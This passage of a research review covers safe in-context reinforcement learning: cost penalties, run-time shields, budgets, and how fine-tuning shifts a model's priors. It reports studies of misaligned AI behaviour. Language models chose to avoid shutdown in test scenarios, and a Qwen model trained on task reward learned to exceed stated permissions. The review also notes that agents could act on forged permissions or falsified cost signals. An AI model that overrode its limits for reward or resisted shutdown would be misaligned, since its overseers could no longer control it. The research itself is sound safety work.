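Safe AD keeps episodes with many collisions in the training data and labels them with a high cost, so it isn't strictly a filter. If training succeeds, the model can still reproduce the high-cost behaviour, and a user can request it by setting a high cost target.

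Moeini and colleagues made their tests harder than those in earlier work by placing goals and obstacles mostly near the centre of the room for training and mostly near the edge for testing. In the usual DarkRoom experiment, the test goals lie among the training goals, so a model can succeed by interpolating between rooms it was trained on. Safe AD did fairly well in the harder DarkRoom. Its reward rose and its cost fell as its context grew, though more slowly than with SCARED, a method that trains on reward and cost directly. In a continuous version with simulated robots, its return improved but its cost did not fall. With Ant, a four-legged robot that must run without exceeding a hidden speed limit, its cost rose and its return declined. Safe AD also failed to respond properly to the cost target. In DarkRoom, its total return tended to fall as the permitted cost rose.

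### A teacher that searches and then exploits

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether better histories would help. They argued that PPO-Lagrangian histories show a policy improving but were not designed to show how to search an unknown place while using little of the budget, or what to do when little of it is left. So they wrote a teacher that does both. Like the student, it does not know where the goal or the obstacles are.

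Their DarkRoom is a 13-by-13 grid with 50 hidden obstacles. At each cell the teacher tries a new move with probability

0.1 + 0.9 · B / B_max,

where B is the budget left in this episode and B_max is the largest budget used, which is 15. Otherwise it waits, although it must move after two waits in a row. With the full budget it always explores, and with a third of the budget left it tries something new 40% of the time. It never repeats a move that led to a collision. Once it has found the goal, it stops searching and takes the shortest route on which it has seen no cost.

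In the running tasks, the teacher learns about danger more directly. It has to exceed a hidden speed limit to locate it. The teacher speeds up every 25 steps as long as the budget can cover another attempt. The first cost shows that it has exceeded the limit, and it goes back to the last speed that incurred no cost. If enough budget remains at the start of a later episode, it tries a speed between that one and the speed that incurred the cost, to locate the limit more precisely.

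Kwon and colleagues collected two sets of histories with this teacher. In one, every episode started with the maximum budget. In the other, they drew a starting budget at random for each history. The student again receives two extra numbers, the reward still to come and the budget left. Kwon and colleagues divided the possible combinations of these numbers into 400 cells. In DarkRoom, the fixed-budget histories filled 179 cells, and the varied-budget histories filled all 400. With a fixed budget, the remaining budget is small only after the teacher has run into things, so the student never sees an episode that starts with a small budget.

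The varied budgets clearly helped in DarkRoom. Safe AD's return over the last episodes rose by 0.167, to 0.894, its average cost per episode fell by about 0.8, to 3.85, and it exceeded its budget 8.5 percentage points less often. The direction of these changes was the same in all three training runs. In HalfCheetah, another running task, the average return also rose and the cost fell.

In the other three environments, Safe AD earned more reward with varied budgets but also incurred more cost. In PointGoal and CarGoal, where a simulated robot has to find a hidden goal among hidden hazards, its success rate nearly doubled, while its average cost per episode rose by about 0.8 in PointGoal and 1.5 in CarGoal. In Ant, the cost rose by about 1.0 on average but fell in one of the three training runs, so this result is weak. A second version of the model, with a cost multiplier that changes at run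 time, also gave mixed results outside DarkRoom.

Kwon and colleagues point out a mismatch between training and testing in this comparison. The test budgets covered the whole range, but the fixed-budget models had trained only on episodes that started with the maximum. The size of the benefit is therefore partly a result of the test's design. The mismatch is still useful for learning what a model can do without examples. The fixed-budget models had seen every kind of move that caution requires, including how the teacher behaves when its budget runs low. Yet in DarkRoom they did not combine these into equally good behaviour in episodes that started with a small budget. Leaving out these examples of caution made the agent less safe.

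### Safer histories did not always produce safer students

Another experiment by Kwon and colleagues comes closer to removing unsafe histories, although they designed it to study the teacher's skill. They used a stronger and a weaker version of the teacher. The weaker one used an earlier stage of the same controller or, in DarkRoom, took some actions at random, so it earned about half as much reward as the stronger one after the search. It also exceeded its budget more often in every environment. They trained students on 16 varied-budget histories per task and changed only the share that came from the stronger teacher, in steps from 0 to 100%. Moving from all weak to all strong therefore replaces a less safe set of histories with a safer one of the same size.

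The table gives the percentage of episodes that went over budget, for the teachers in the training histories and for Safe AD on the test tasks.

| Environment | Weaker teacher | Stronger teacher | Student of weaker only | Student of stronger only | Best mixture (share from stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 5.3 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 23.9 | 20.0 (75%) |
| PointGoal | 25.8 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 13.3 (75%) |
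| CarGoal | 33.4 | 12.7 | 25.7 | 24.0 | 15.9 (25%) |
| HalfCheetah | 25.6 | 12.3 | 17.3 | 29.8 | 10.5 (75%) |
| Ant | 12.5 | 7.3 | 27.2 | 48.0 | 15.4 (75%) |

Safer histories produced a slightly safer student in DarkRoom and the two navigation tasks, but a less safe one in the two running tasks. In HalfCheetah, the stronger teacher went over budget half as often as the weaker one, but its student went over budget far more often than the weaker teacher's student. The same reversal occurred in Ant, where the stronger teacher's student went over budget in almost half its episodes.

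The weaker teacher's students may have been safer partly because they were less skilled. The stronger teacher's students scored more than twice as high in both running tasks, 463 against 166 in HalfCheetah and 419 against 189 in Ant. A robot that can run fast will break a hidden speed limit more often than one that can't, unless it has learned equally well when to slow down.

In all five environments, the lowest rate came from a mixture rather than from the safer histories alone. This is weak evidence that a student benefits from seeing some failures. Each mixture had only three training runs, the rates vary irregularly as the share changes, and in PointGoal the best mixture beat the stronger teacher's histories by less than one percentage point. The two teachers also differ in more than safety, and both sets of histories sometimes exceed the budget.

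The students' rates are not directly comparable with the teachers', because the students faced new tasks. In DarkRoom and the navigation tasks, the goals and hazards were in unfamiliar places. Still, a behaviour that is rare in the training histories can be common in a new environment. In DarkRoom, the teachers went over budget in about one episode in twenty, and their students did so in about one in four or five.

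### Can a learner do what no history shows?

The argument for filtering starts from a distilled model's training loss, which favours only actions that a teacher took. If no teacher drove through obstacles to reach the goal sooner, training never directly favoured doing so, and the model has no example of it to imitate.

Several results support this. Laskin and colleagues' expert-only model, the noise-based version of Safe AD and the fixed-budget students in DarkRoom all did worse because their training data lacked certain examples, and none of them compensated for the gap.

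Filtering should work best against unsafe behaviour that requires a long, specific sequence of actions. An agent is unlikely to find a hidden key and then a hidden door by chance, and if its training included nothing similar, it may never get the reward that would lead it to continue.

Much unsafe behaviour consists of ordinary actions taken in the wrong place. In DarkRoom, a step to the left is the same action whether the next cell is empty or holds an obstacle. A developer who deletes every history with a collision still leaves steps to the left in the training data. From the remaining histories, the model still learns to explore unknown cells, remember where it found reward and return there by a short route. If the shortest route in a new room runs through an obstacle, these skills together could lead the model to collide with it, even though no remaining history showed a collision.

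In Lee and colleagues' three-task experiment, the model joined pieces of demonstrations from two tasks into a path for the third, which shows that a model can find a path missing from its training data. The experiment had no penalties for unsafe behaviour, so it doesn't show how often a model would rebuild such behaviour.

Strict filtering can also remove the examples of detecting danger and correcting for it. Marks saw the same weakness in expert-only data, where the reward never varies. If a developer keeps only histories without collisions, the cost is zero at every step of the training data, so the model cannot learn what a cost means for its next action. When it hits its first obstacle in a new room, it receives a nonzero cost, which never appeared in that data, and it may continue as before.

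The teacher built by Kwon and colleagues never repeats a move that incurred a cost, but this rule is visible only in histories that contain a cost. In the running tasks, the teacher searches for the speed limit until it incurs its first cost, then begins to adjust its speed carefully. A filter that allowed no costs would leave only histories in which the robot had not yet found the limit, so the student would see only a teacher that keeps speeding up.

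Cutting only the collisions from each history would not solve the problem. Later episodes would still show the teacher walking around a certain cell, but the collision that explained why would be missing. The student could learn that teachers sometimes take detours, but it would have no evidence that costs are the reason.

Run and Ding reach a related conclusion about tasks that change while the agent is at work, for instance when the reward moves. An agent in such a task has to notice when part of its context no longer applies. If all its training histories come from stable tasks, it may instead learn to repeat whatever earned a high return before. Run and Ding therefore argue that a filter should discard episodes with low returns but also preserve the transitions that show when older experience stopped being valid. They also propose checking whether the training data contains cases where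 useful context becomes invalid, and whether training rewards the model for changing its behaviour. The check should apply to each training window, since a dataset can be varied as a whole while every window is consistent.

The survey doesn't discuss removing unsafe histories, so applying it to danger is an inference. But a first collision is much the same kind of event, because the context had suggested that the route was good and the agent should now stop trusting that part of the context. On this reasoning, a developer should keep histories in which a teacher acts unsafely and then changes course, and drop those in which it keeps acting unsafely for the sake of reward. Nobody has compared such a selective filter with a strict one.

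The existing results can't decide between the two arguments because each is about a different failure. The argument for filtering is that the agent won't set out to do harm that it has never seen earn reward. The argument against strict filtering is that the agent may do harm through ignorance, and reward may then reinforce that harm because the agent has not learned to treat cost as a reason to stop. To distinguish these failures, an experiment would have to follow the agent after a harmful action had earned it more reward than the safe alternative, rather than only count collisions in early episodes.

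*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment on language models, with much larger models and a simpler test. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining text, reduced the rate to 31%. Leaving the web text alone and adding documents about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the training data, reduced it to 9%. On questions not covered by the added documents, the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%. These documents often describe an AI system that considers the harmful action and decides against it. Tice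 and colleagues suggest that this may be why adding them worked better than filtering, which left the model ignorant of such situations. That fits the argument for keeping examples of correction. However, the filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, and each scenario was a single question with no reward and no chance to learn from earlier answers. The experiment therefore measured how likely the models were to choose the misaligned action at the start, but did not test what the filtered model would do after a context in which that choice had been rewarded.

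## Do penalties in training still hold while the agent adapts?

A penalty can change behaviour that filtering may miss, because the agent takes the unsafe action during training and the penalty updates its weights. Once the weights are frozen, penalties can no longer change them. How the agent responds to harm then depends on what it can observe, so it helps to distinguish two signals that are both called reward.

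### The reward that trains the weights and the reward in the context

The training reward is the score that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the weights, so it determines how the network comes to respond to each kind of context. The observed reward is the series of numbers in the agent's context, which the agent can use as evidence about the present task. In RL² these are usually the same numbers. In the Bayesian account, an ideal agent uses the observed reward to update its posterior and then takes the action with the highest expected training reward, even after training, when nobody computes the training reward any more.

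A developer can subtract a penalty from either signal or both. Suppose a safe route to the goal earns 8 and a shortcut earns 10. In some rooms an obstacle lies on the shortcut, and hitting it carries a penalty of 5.

If the penalty enters only the training reward, the context shows 10 for the shortcut whether or not the agent hit anything. An agent with no other way to sense the collision can't tell rooms with the obstacle from rooms without it, so its choice depends on how common each kind was in training. If a share p of the training rooms had the obstacle, the shortcut is worth 10 − 5p on average. The ideal agent takes it in every room if p is below 0.4 and in none if p is above 0.4. Either way, experience in a new room doesn't correct the choice.

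If the penalty enters both signals, the context shows a reward of 5 after a collision, so the agent can try the shortcut once and go back to the safe route. This caution lasts only as long as someone keeps subtracting the penalty. If an operator connects the agent to the raw reward, collisions no longer lower the reward it sees, and every room looks free of obstacles.

A penalty in the observed reward could also work without any safety training. An ordinary in-context learner that observes a reward of 5 for the shortcut and 8 for the safe route should choose the safe route, and should switch to the shortcut when the penalty stops.

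Developers can also record harm separately from reward in the context and subtract the penalty only in the training reward. The agent can then distinguish an action that did harm from one that earned little. But with a fixed penalty, the agent can still learn an unsafe policy in any task where the extra reward from doing harm exceeds the penalty. With a penalty of 5, the ideal agent would drive through the obstacle if the shortcut earned 14, because 14 − 5 = 9, which is more than 8. These conclusions follow from the theory of ideal agents and are not measurements.

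Some penalties do not change the preferred behaviour at all. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied reward shaping, where a designer adds extra rewards to speed up learning. They proved that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ can be any function of the state, called a potential, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode the extra terms cancel in pairs, and what remains depends only on where the episode starts and ends. Suppose a developer sets Φ to −5 on obstacles and 0 elsewhere, with γ equal to 1. The agent loses 5 when it drives onto an obstacle and gets 5 back when it drives off, so crossing is free overall. Such a penalty may steer early exploration, but it leaves the best policy as unsafe as before. A collision penalty has to stay paid.

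The theorem also assumes that the agent's information is fixed. If the shaped reward enters the context, it can reveal hidden facts about the room, and an in-context learner may then do better by acting differently.

### How SCARED sets the penalty

Moeini and colleagues compared Safe AD with SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual), which trains like RL² but on both reward and cost. The context holds the reward and cost of every step, and the agent also receives the budget left in the current episode.

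SCARED's multiplier, which sets the penalty for harm, rises and falls during training, like the one in the algorithm that produced Safe AD's histories. The standard approach would give every episode its own multiplier, λ_k, because the budget applies to every episode. Moeini and colleagues rejected that approach for two reasons. A developer would have to fix the number of episodes before training. And if a training run contained fewer episodes than there were multipliers, the later multipliers would receive fewer updates, making training less stable.

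They use a single multiplier λ instead. Write g_k = E[G_c(τ_k)] − δ for the amount by which the expected cost of episode k exceeds the budget. Training alternates between two steps. The first looks for the policy that maximises

E[ΣG(τ_k)] − λ · Σ max(0, g_k).

The second updates the multiplier according to the worst episode:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · max_k g_k),

where η is a step size.

Suppose the budget is 2 and the expected costs of three episodes are 5, 2 and 1. The excesses are 3, 0 and −1. If the penalty added these up, the −1 would offset part of the 3, and an agent could explore recklessly in early episodes and compensate with lower costs in later ones. SCARED counts only positive excesses, so the penalty is 3λ and the multiplier rises by 3η.

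According to the accompanying theorem, the fixed points of this procedure are exactly the solutions of the original problem. If the multiplier λ has stopped changing, the worst excess can't be positive, since a positive excess would increase λ. Every episode is therefore within budget and the penalty is zero. The policy maximises return minus penalty, so no other policy that keeps to the budget can have a higher return. Conversely, a solution of the original problem is a fixed point once λ is large enough, because no extra return from exceeding the budget can then outweigh the penalty.

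The proof assumes that expected return and cost are bounded and change continuously with the policy, that an optimal policy within the budget exists, and that the constrained problem has the same value as its penalised version. It also treats the first step as an exact search over policies, which no neural network performs. Moeini and colleagues leave open whether training converges. The proof covers only what an ideally trained agent would do on its training problem and doesn't connect the training tasks with the test tasks, so only experiments can show whether the agent stays within its budget in a new room.

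### Training near the centre and testing near the edge

The experiments used a 9-by-9 DarkRoom with obstacles (25, for example), two navigation tasks with a simulated point robot and a simulated car, and the running tasks HalfCheetah and Ant.

For DarkRoom and the navigation tasks, Moeini and colleagues placed goals and obstacles by distance d from the centre, with probability proportional to e^(−αd) in training and e^(αd) in testing. They prove that the two distributions separate completely as α goes to infinity, but they used α = 0.5 in the experiments. A corner of the 9-by-9 room is about 5.7 cells from the centre, so its probability was about a seventeenth of the centre's in training and about 17 times the centre's in testing. The shift is large, but the agent will have met some obstacles near the edge during training. The running tasks changed less, since the test used held-out target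 speeds from the same range as in training.

SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all five environments, and it did better than Safe AD in each. More data doesn't explain the difference, since in DarkRoom SCARED used about 1 million steps of experience and Safe AD used about 4 million. SCARED's network there was also about a quarter of the size. Larger cost budgets led to higher returns. The highest episode cost in a run stayed close to the budget, and Moeini and colleagues report that nearly all episodes kept within it.

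They also compared SCARED with two methods that change their weights at test time. MAML with a penalty learns starting weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task, and subtracts costs from the reward. SafeMeta, by Xu and Zhu, learns to make one weight update that accounts for the cost constraint. Neither uses a record of earlier episodes to choose actions. MAML did not become both safe and successful in any environment. SafeMeta earned high returns in the running tasks but did not reduce its violations, and neither method's behaviour varied with the budget.

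Moeini and colleagues conclude that updating weights without a memory of past episodes is not enough to control cost. Their comparison supports this only loosely, because the methods also differ in their networks and training algorithms. It does show that an agent with frozen weights can become safer with experience, sometimes more so than agents that keep updating theirs.

### What the agent has learned to avoid

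The agent can detect the obstacles in these rooms only by hitting them, and their positions change from task to task, so training can't have taught it to avoid particular cells. Training could still have taught it to be cautious about unknown cells in general. It could also have taught the agent to respond to costs by not returning to where they occurred and by taking fewer risks as the budget runs down, but the agent can respond this way only if the costs appear in its context.

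SCARED's budget works like Safe AD's cost target. If a user enters a higher budget, the agent takes more risks with the same weights, so SCARED can by design still reach high-cost policies.

Moeini and colleagues varied the length of the context, the size of the network and the way the multiplier is updated, but they did not test what happens when the costs are removed, delayed or falsified. They say that their method needs an available cost signal and does not remove the risk from hazards that the signal leaves out.

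Nobody has measured how a sensor that always reports zero would affect the agent. The context would look like the record of an agent that had hit nothing, and the remaining budget would never fall. An agent that had learned to rely on the signal would probably go back over the same obstacles whenever they lay on a route that had led to the goal, and each success would make it more likely to take that route again. False alarms would probably keep it away from harmless cells.

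A researcher could test this with little effort by setting the cost input of an agent trained with the penalty to zero, recording its true costs separately, and comparing them with those of an agent trained on reward alone. If the costs matched, the penalised agent would have learned little beyond how to react to the cost signal. If its costs were still lower, it would also have learned some caution that doesn't depend on that signal.

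### Checking each action before the agent takes it

Adding a check after training and measuring how much it helps is another way to see what the penalty failed to prevent. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that a frozen SCARED agent may still give probability to actions that would break its safety limit. If training had already removed these actions, checking the agent's proposals would make no difference.

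Their check uses a critic, a network that predicts how much cost will follow an action in the rest of the episode. They train four critics with the agent, freeze them, and use the highest of the four predictions, Q(a), to guard against underestimates. If B is the remaining budget and π(a) the agent's probability for action a, the soft version of the check gives each action the weight

π(a) · exp(−max(0, Q(a) − B)),

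and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Actions within the budget keep their full weight. The others lose more the further they exceed it. The hard version gives an action no weight if Q(a) is greater than B, and if no action passes, it picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose an agent with a remaining budget of 2 has three options.

| Action | Agent's probability | Predicted cost | After the soft check | After the hard check |
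|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.60 | 5 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Left | 0.30 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Wait | 0.10 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Like softmax, the soft check keeps every action possible. If a new context made the agent more inclined to go straight ahead, that action's probability after the check would also rise. The hard check multiplies the action's probability by zero, so as long as the prediction doesn't change, the probability stays at zero however strongly the agent prefers the action.

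Even the hard check could allow a blocked action again, because the critics use the same context as the agent, and that context could lower their predictions. The version Kwon and colleagues ran is somewhat looser than the formula because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the environment, before making the comparison. In the tasks with continuous movement, the check can't evaluate every possible action, so it draws eight proposals from the agent and chooses among those.

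With the soft check, the average cost per episode in DarkRoom fell from 1.66 to 0.87 while the return rose from 0.62 to 0.90. In Ant, the cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34 and the return rose from 248 to 324. In HalfCheetah, the cost fell by 81%, but the return also fell, from 253 to 154. In the two navigation tasks, the agent with the check had a higher cost than plain SCARED at first, but a lower one from the third episode with the point robot and the second with the car. Kwon and colleagues require only the average cost over all episodes to stay within budget, a weaker standard than SCARED's own, so early episodes with a high cost can count as acceptable.

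The penalty's shortcomings don't explain all of this improvement, because the new agent's network was also trained to predict the next internal state, reward and cost. Kwon and colleagues separated the two changes in DarkRoom.

| Version | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED | 0.625 | 1.660 |
| Extra training without the check | 0.808 | 2.002 |
| Check without the extra training | 0.770 | 1.747 |
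| Both | 0.898 | 0.920 |

Each change alone raised the return and slightly raised the cost, and the cost fell only when they were combined. Among agents with the extra training, the check reduced the cost from 2.002 to 0.920, so without it these agents were still choosing many actions that a good cost prediction would have ruled out. In DarkRoom the check also ran while the agent gathered its training data, so part of its effect may have come through the weights.

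The check depends on accurate predictions. Kwon and colleagues proved that the safety margin after one action is at least the margin before it, minus the critic's error and the error in predicting the next internal state. They say this doesn't guarantee safety over a whole run. The prediction error was largest in HalfCheetah, where the hard check led to a higher return and a higher safety cost than the soft one, so a stricter check can be less safe when small errors decide which actions pass.

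HalfCheetah also shows that a run-time check can't help when the agent proposes no acceptable action. While budget remained, the soft check still let through an action beyond the threshold in 22.5% of decisions, compared with less than 3% in each of the other environments. In about a fifth of decisions, none of the frozen policy's eight proposals was acceptable by the critics' estimates, and doubling the number to 16 made almost no difference.

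### When adaptation outlasts training

The same work contains the most direct evidence on whether safety lasts as the agent keeps adapting. Kwon and colleagues trained two versions of the agent in DarkRoom, one on sequences of about 10 episodes and the other on sequences of about 50, then ran both for 50 episodes. At episode 10, the version trained on shorter sequences had the lower cost, 1.15 against 2.38. By episode 50, its cost had risen to 4.66, while the other version's had fallen to 0.62.

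They also ran the navigation agents for 100 episodes, although the agents had trained on sequences of about 20. With the point robot, the average cost rose from 1.7 at episode 20 to 11.5 at episode 100. It rose even though the budget was reset after every episode and the context window, which dropped old steps as new ones came in, never held more steps than in training.

The rise in cost is large, but budgets in this task range from 10 to 50, so an average cost of 11.5 need not mean that most episodes went over budget. The return also fell, from 0.64 to 0.34. With the car, the return had fallen to 0.04 by episode 50, and the cost was lower than at episode 20. If an agent had learned to earn more reward by causing harm, its cost and return would both have risen. These agents seem to have lost the ability to do the task, and in one case they also became less cautious.

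This fits Ortega and colleagues' warning that theory does not determine how a network responds to histories longer than its training sequences. It also means that a safety test of 20 episodes gives little evidence about how the agent will behave in the hundredth episode. Both problems appeared in agents that had a penalty in training and a check at run time.

### A penalty that changes during use

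Kwon and colleagues tried a different correction on Safe AD. Their method, A-Lag, short for action-level Lagrangian, keeps a multiplier that continues to change after training. An added output of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action, c(a), and the agent chooses actions with probability proportional to

π(a) · exp(−λ · c(a)).

The multiplier λ starts at zero. After each episode it moves by

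η · (cost of the episode − budget) / B_max,

where B_max is again the largest budget used in training, and it stays between zero and an upper limit. In DarkRoom the limit and η are both 1, and B_max is 15. If the agent has a budget of 5 and incurs a cost of 11, λ rises by 0.4. An action with a predicted cost one unit higher than another's then loses about a third of its odds against it. If the next episode costs only 2, λ falls by 0.2.

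This is again soft reweighting, so every action stays possible. The upper limit further restricts the correction. Kwon and colleagues chose the largest tested value up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its return on training tasks. They proved that a higher multiplier never increases the expected predicted cost in a fixed context. The actual cost can still increase because different actions lead to different contexts and the prediction covers only the next step.

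In Ant, A-Lag exceeded its budget in 18.4% of episodes, compared with 35.6% for Safe AD. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag's rate was higher, at 15.8% compared with 12.3%. These differences could partly reflect the fact that A-Lag was a separately trained model, so Kwon and colleagues also ran it with the multiplier held at zero. The table gives the violation rate, which is the share of episodes over budget, and the excess cost, which is the average amount over budget, counting episodes within budget as zero.

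| Environment | Measure | Safe AD | A-Lag, multiplier held at 0 | A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | Violation rate | 0.229 | 0.209 | 0.180 |
| | Excess cost | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| PointGoal | Violation rate | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.137 |
| | Excess cost | 4.20 | 4.24 | 3.88 |
| CarGoal | Violation rate | 0.207 | 0.201 | 0.164 |
| | Excess cost | 5.84 | 5.72 | 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | Violation rate | 0.123 | 0.182 | 0.158 |
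| | Excess cost | 2.46 | 2.20 | 1.99 |
| Ant | Violation rate | 0.356 | 0.210 | 0.184 |
| | Excess cost | 2.17 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

The multiplier's effect is the difference between the last two columns. It lowered the violation rate in every environment, including HalfCheetah, although the change in PointGoal is negligible. In Ant, it accounts for only a small part of the fall from 0.356 to 0.184. Most of that fall occurred with the multiplier at zero, when the two models differed only by chance variation in training. Each rate is an average over three training runs, and both models used the same data and the same training objective for the policy. If chance variation in training can move the violation rate by 15 percentage points, one agent passing a safety test is weak evidence that another agent trained the same way would pass.

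In Ant, A-Lag exceeded its budget about half as often as Safe AD, but each violation was about twice as large (around 12 over budget, against 6), so the excess cost stayed near 2.2. The multiplier itself raised the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag exceeded its budget more often than Safe AD but by less each time, about 13 against 20. Kwon and colleagues point out that earlier work in this area, including the work on SCARED, reported average costs, which can hide frequent or large violations.

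The correction also depends on the cost signal. If the signal were always zero, every episode would appear to be under budget, λ would stay at zero, and the agent would act as if it had no correction. Kwon and colleagues did not apply A-Lag to SCARED or compare the two, so nobody knows whether a changing multiplier would add much to an agent already trained with penalties.

### Penalties for ignoring stated permissions

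Language models can be told their limits in words, which allows a different test of what a penalty teaches. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks where a model can finish the job within its permissions but can get more reward by exceeding them. The instructions state the limits in every task. In one task, the model completes jobs partly by calling an outside service and has an allowance for those calls. Extra calls get more real work done, so the reward isn't faulty in the usual sense, but it doesn't account for the allowance.

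Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning, either on the task reward alone or with 1 subtracted from the task reward of any run that contained a violation. The penalty is the same for small and large violations. Avoiding violations earns the most reward only if the penalty exceeds the gap between the best task reward with a violation and the best without one. If those were 0.9 and 0.6, any penalty above 0.3 would be enough in principle.

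Training on task reward alone taught the model to break the rules, even when few training tasks rewarded doing so. In one experiment, only 25% did. After 128 updates, the model broke the rules in 97.9% of attempts at a task with the outside service, earning more each time than any permitted strategy could.

The penalty reduced violations on 32 new tasks in which the evidence required for approval changed during the work. A model trained with the penalty on resource limits finished without any violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task reward alone. Both models completed all of the real work. When Shen applied the penalty to a model that had already learned to break the rules, it removed only some of the rule-breaking.

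Some tasks came in pairs with the same work and reward but different permissions, so that a run that broke the rules in one was allowed in the other. The trained model adapted when its permissions were wider, so it had not simply learned to avoid the outside service. Like SCARED, it had learned to take its limits from its context, though it used a written permission rather than a budget and a record of costs.

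That is useful when the permission is genuine, as it was by design in these tasks. But a model that acts on the permissions it reads may also act on a forged one, much as SCARED might act on a false cost reading. The 89.1% is also a rate over separate tasks, so it does not measure how the model would behave after a long context in which breaking the rules had repeatedly been rewarded.

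## Does fine-tuning change more than the starting point?

A researcher could directly test whether fine-tuning limits what an agent can learn later by fine-tuning a copy of an algorithm-distilled agent to avoid obstacles, freezing the weights of both versions, and giving them the same rewarding but unsafe experience. A short search of research papers found no such experiment on this or any similar agent. The available evidence comes from sequence models trained on text or synthetic data, so applying it to agents is an inference.

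The closest work on agents leaves the question open. Kwon and colleagues trained their Safe AD and A-Lag models from scratch on the teacher's histories, so neither model has an earlier version to compare it with. Research on unlearning does retrain a finished agent, to make it forget a particular course of action. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) lowers the reward along the unwanted trajectory until the agent is unlikely to follow it, and counts this as forgetting. In a grid world, the retrained agent did worse on that trajectory and still did well on others. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models. It measures how often the agent still completes its tasks and how closely its actions resemble the forgotten ones. An agent could do well on all these measures even if the old behaviour had only become unlikely.

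There is a theoretical reason to expect fine-tuning to work mostly on the starting point. Kwon and colleagues showed that A-Lag's reweighting of actions by exp(−λ · c(a)) produces the policy π that minimises

KL(π ‖ π_θ) + λ · E[c(a)],

where the first term measures how far π departs from the trained policy π_θ, and c(a) is an action's predicted cost. Developers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning often use an objective of the same form, to preserve what the model can already do. Suppose fine-tuning reached this minimum in every context, and the predicted costs did not depend on the context. It would then subtract a fixed amount from the log odds of a costly action, whatever the context held. With λ at 3 and a cost difference of 1, the odds would fall by a factor of about 20. A learner whose odds double with each example would make that up in four or five examples. Real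 fine-tuning covers only some contexts and rarely reaches the ideal minimum, so what it does elsewhere has to be measured.

### From five hidden processes to one

Arora and colleagues made such measurements with their scaling law, which separates the prior from the other quantities that shape a learning curve. They started with artificial data because they knew its true prior.

Arora and colleagues generated documents from five equally common hidden Markov models and trained GPT-2-style transformers on them. The transformers had between 1 and 16 layers (8 to 114 million parameters) and were trained with about the same amount of compute. To test them, Arora and colleagues filled the context with short sequences from one of the five hidden Markov models and recorded the probability the transformer gave to the correct last symbol of each sequence. Only transformers with at least three layers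 improved as the examples accumulated.

Before any fine-tuning, the law's fitted parameters reflected the structure Arora and colleagues had built into the data. The five priors were noisy but roughly equal, and the efficiency K generally rose with the length of the examples, as expected if longer examples carry more information. When fitted to only the first 5% of a curve, the law predicted the rest with an error of about 5% of the average probability, compared with 6% for the best rival curve.

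Then they fine-tuned the transformers to favour one process, in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues the original training on chosen examples. The examples all came from the favoured process, and their amount ranged from 1% to 100% of five passes over the original data. The fitted prior jumped towards the favoured process once the amount of fine-tuning passed a threshold, rather than shifting gradually, and the threshold was higher for larger transformers.

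Fine-tuning also changed the likelihoods. In the law, a process's likelihood is the probability it assigns to its own examples, which sets the level that in-context learning can eventually reach. With enough fine-tuning, this probability fell for the four disfavoured processes. It changed after roughly the same amount of fine-tuning in transformers of every size, so size mattered much more for the prior than for the likelihoods. Arora and colleagues conclude that small amounts of fine-tuning strongly change the prior but not what the model has learned about each task.

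In an additional experiment, every transformer received the same number of training steps, which left the small ones undertrained. Under SFT, the small models' likelihoods changed much faster than the large models'. Most of this difference disappeared once the amounts of computation matched, so someone who ran only the equal-steps experiment might have concluded incorrectly that fine-tuning is more superficial in large models.

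The estimates after heavy fine-tuning are less reliable than the others. For the 12-layer transformer, the law's error grew from about 3% of the average probability after the lightest fine-tuning to about 11% after the heaviest, and the rival curves fit no better. Part of this growth may be an artefact, because the error is divided by the average probability, which fine-tuning lowers.

### Why preference training disturbed more

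The second method was direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected text. The preferred text, y_w, came from the favoured process and the rejected one, y_l, from one of the other four. If p_ref is the model before fine-tuning and p_θ the model being trained, DPO minimises the average of

−log σ( β log [p_θ(y_w) / p_ref(y_w)] − β log [p_θ(y_l) / p_ref(y_l)] ),

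where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the differences count.

Arora and colleagues used a tenth as much data for DPO as for SFT, from 0.1% to 10% of five passes. DPO still changed the likelihoods of all five processes, and lowered even the favoured one's. As the amount of DPO grew, the learning curves changed shape and every law fitted them worse. In the undertrained small transformers, the favoured process collapsed completely and no law could describe the result.

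The likely cause is that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. Suppose the original model gives both texts the same probability, and training makes the preferred text half as likely and the rejected text 200 times less likely. The difference between the two logarithms rises from 0 to log 100, or about 4.6, so the loss falls even though the model has become less likely to produce the preferred text. The SFT loss, by contrast, rises whenever the chosen examples become less likely. SFT also never trains directly against the disfavoured processes, whereas DPO does so with every pair.

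A method that directly suppresses unwanted behaviour can lower the level that the behaviour eventually reaches, which a lower prior can't do. But in these experiments it also damaged behaviour that the developer wanted to keep.

### Llama before and after post-training

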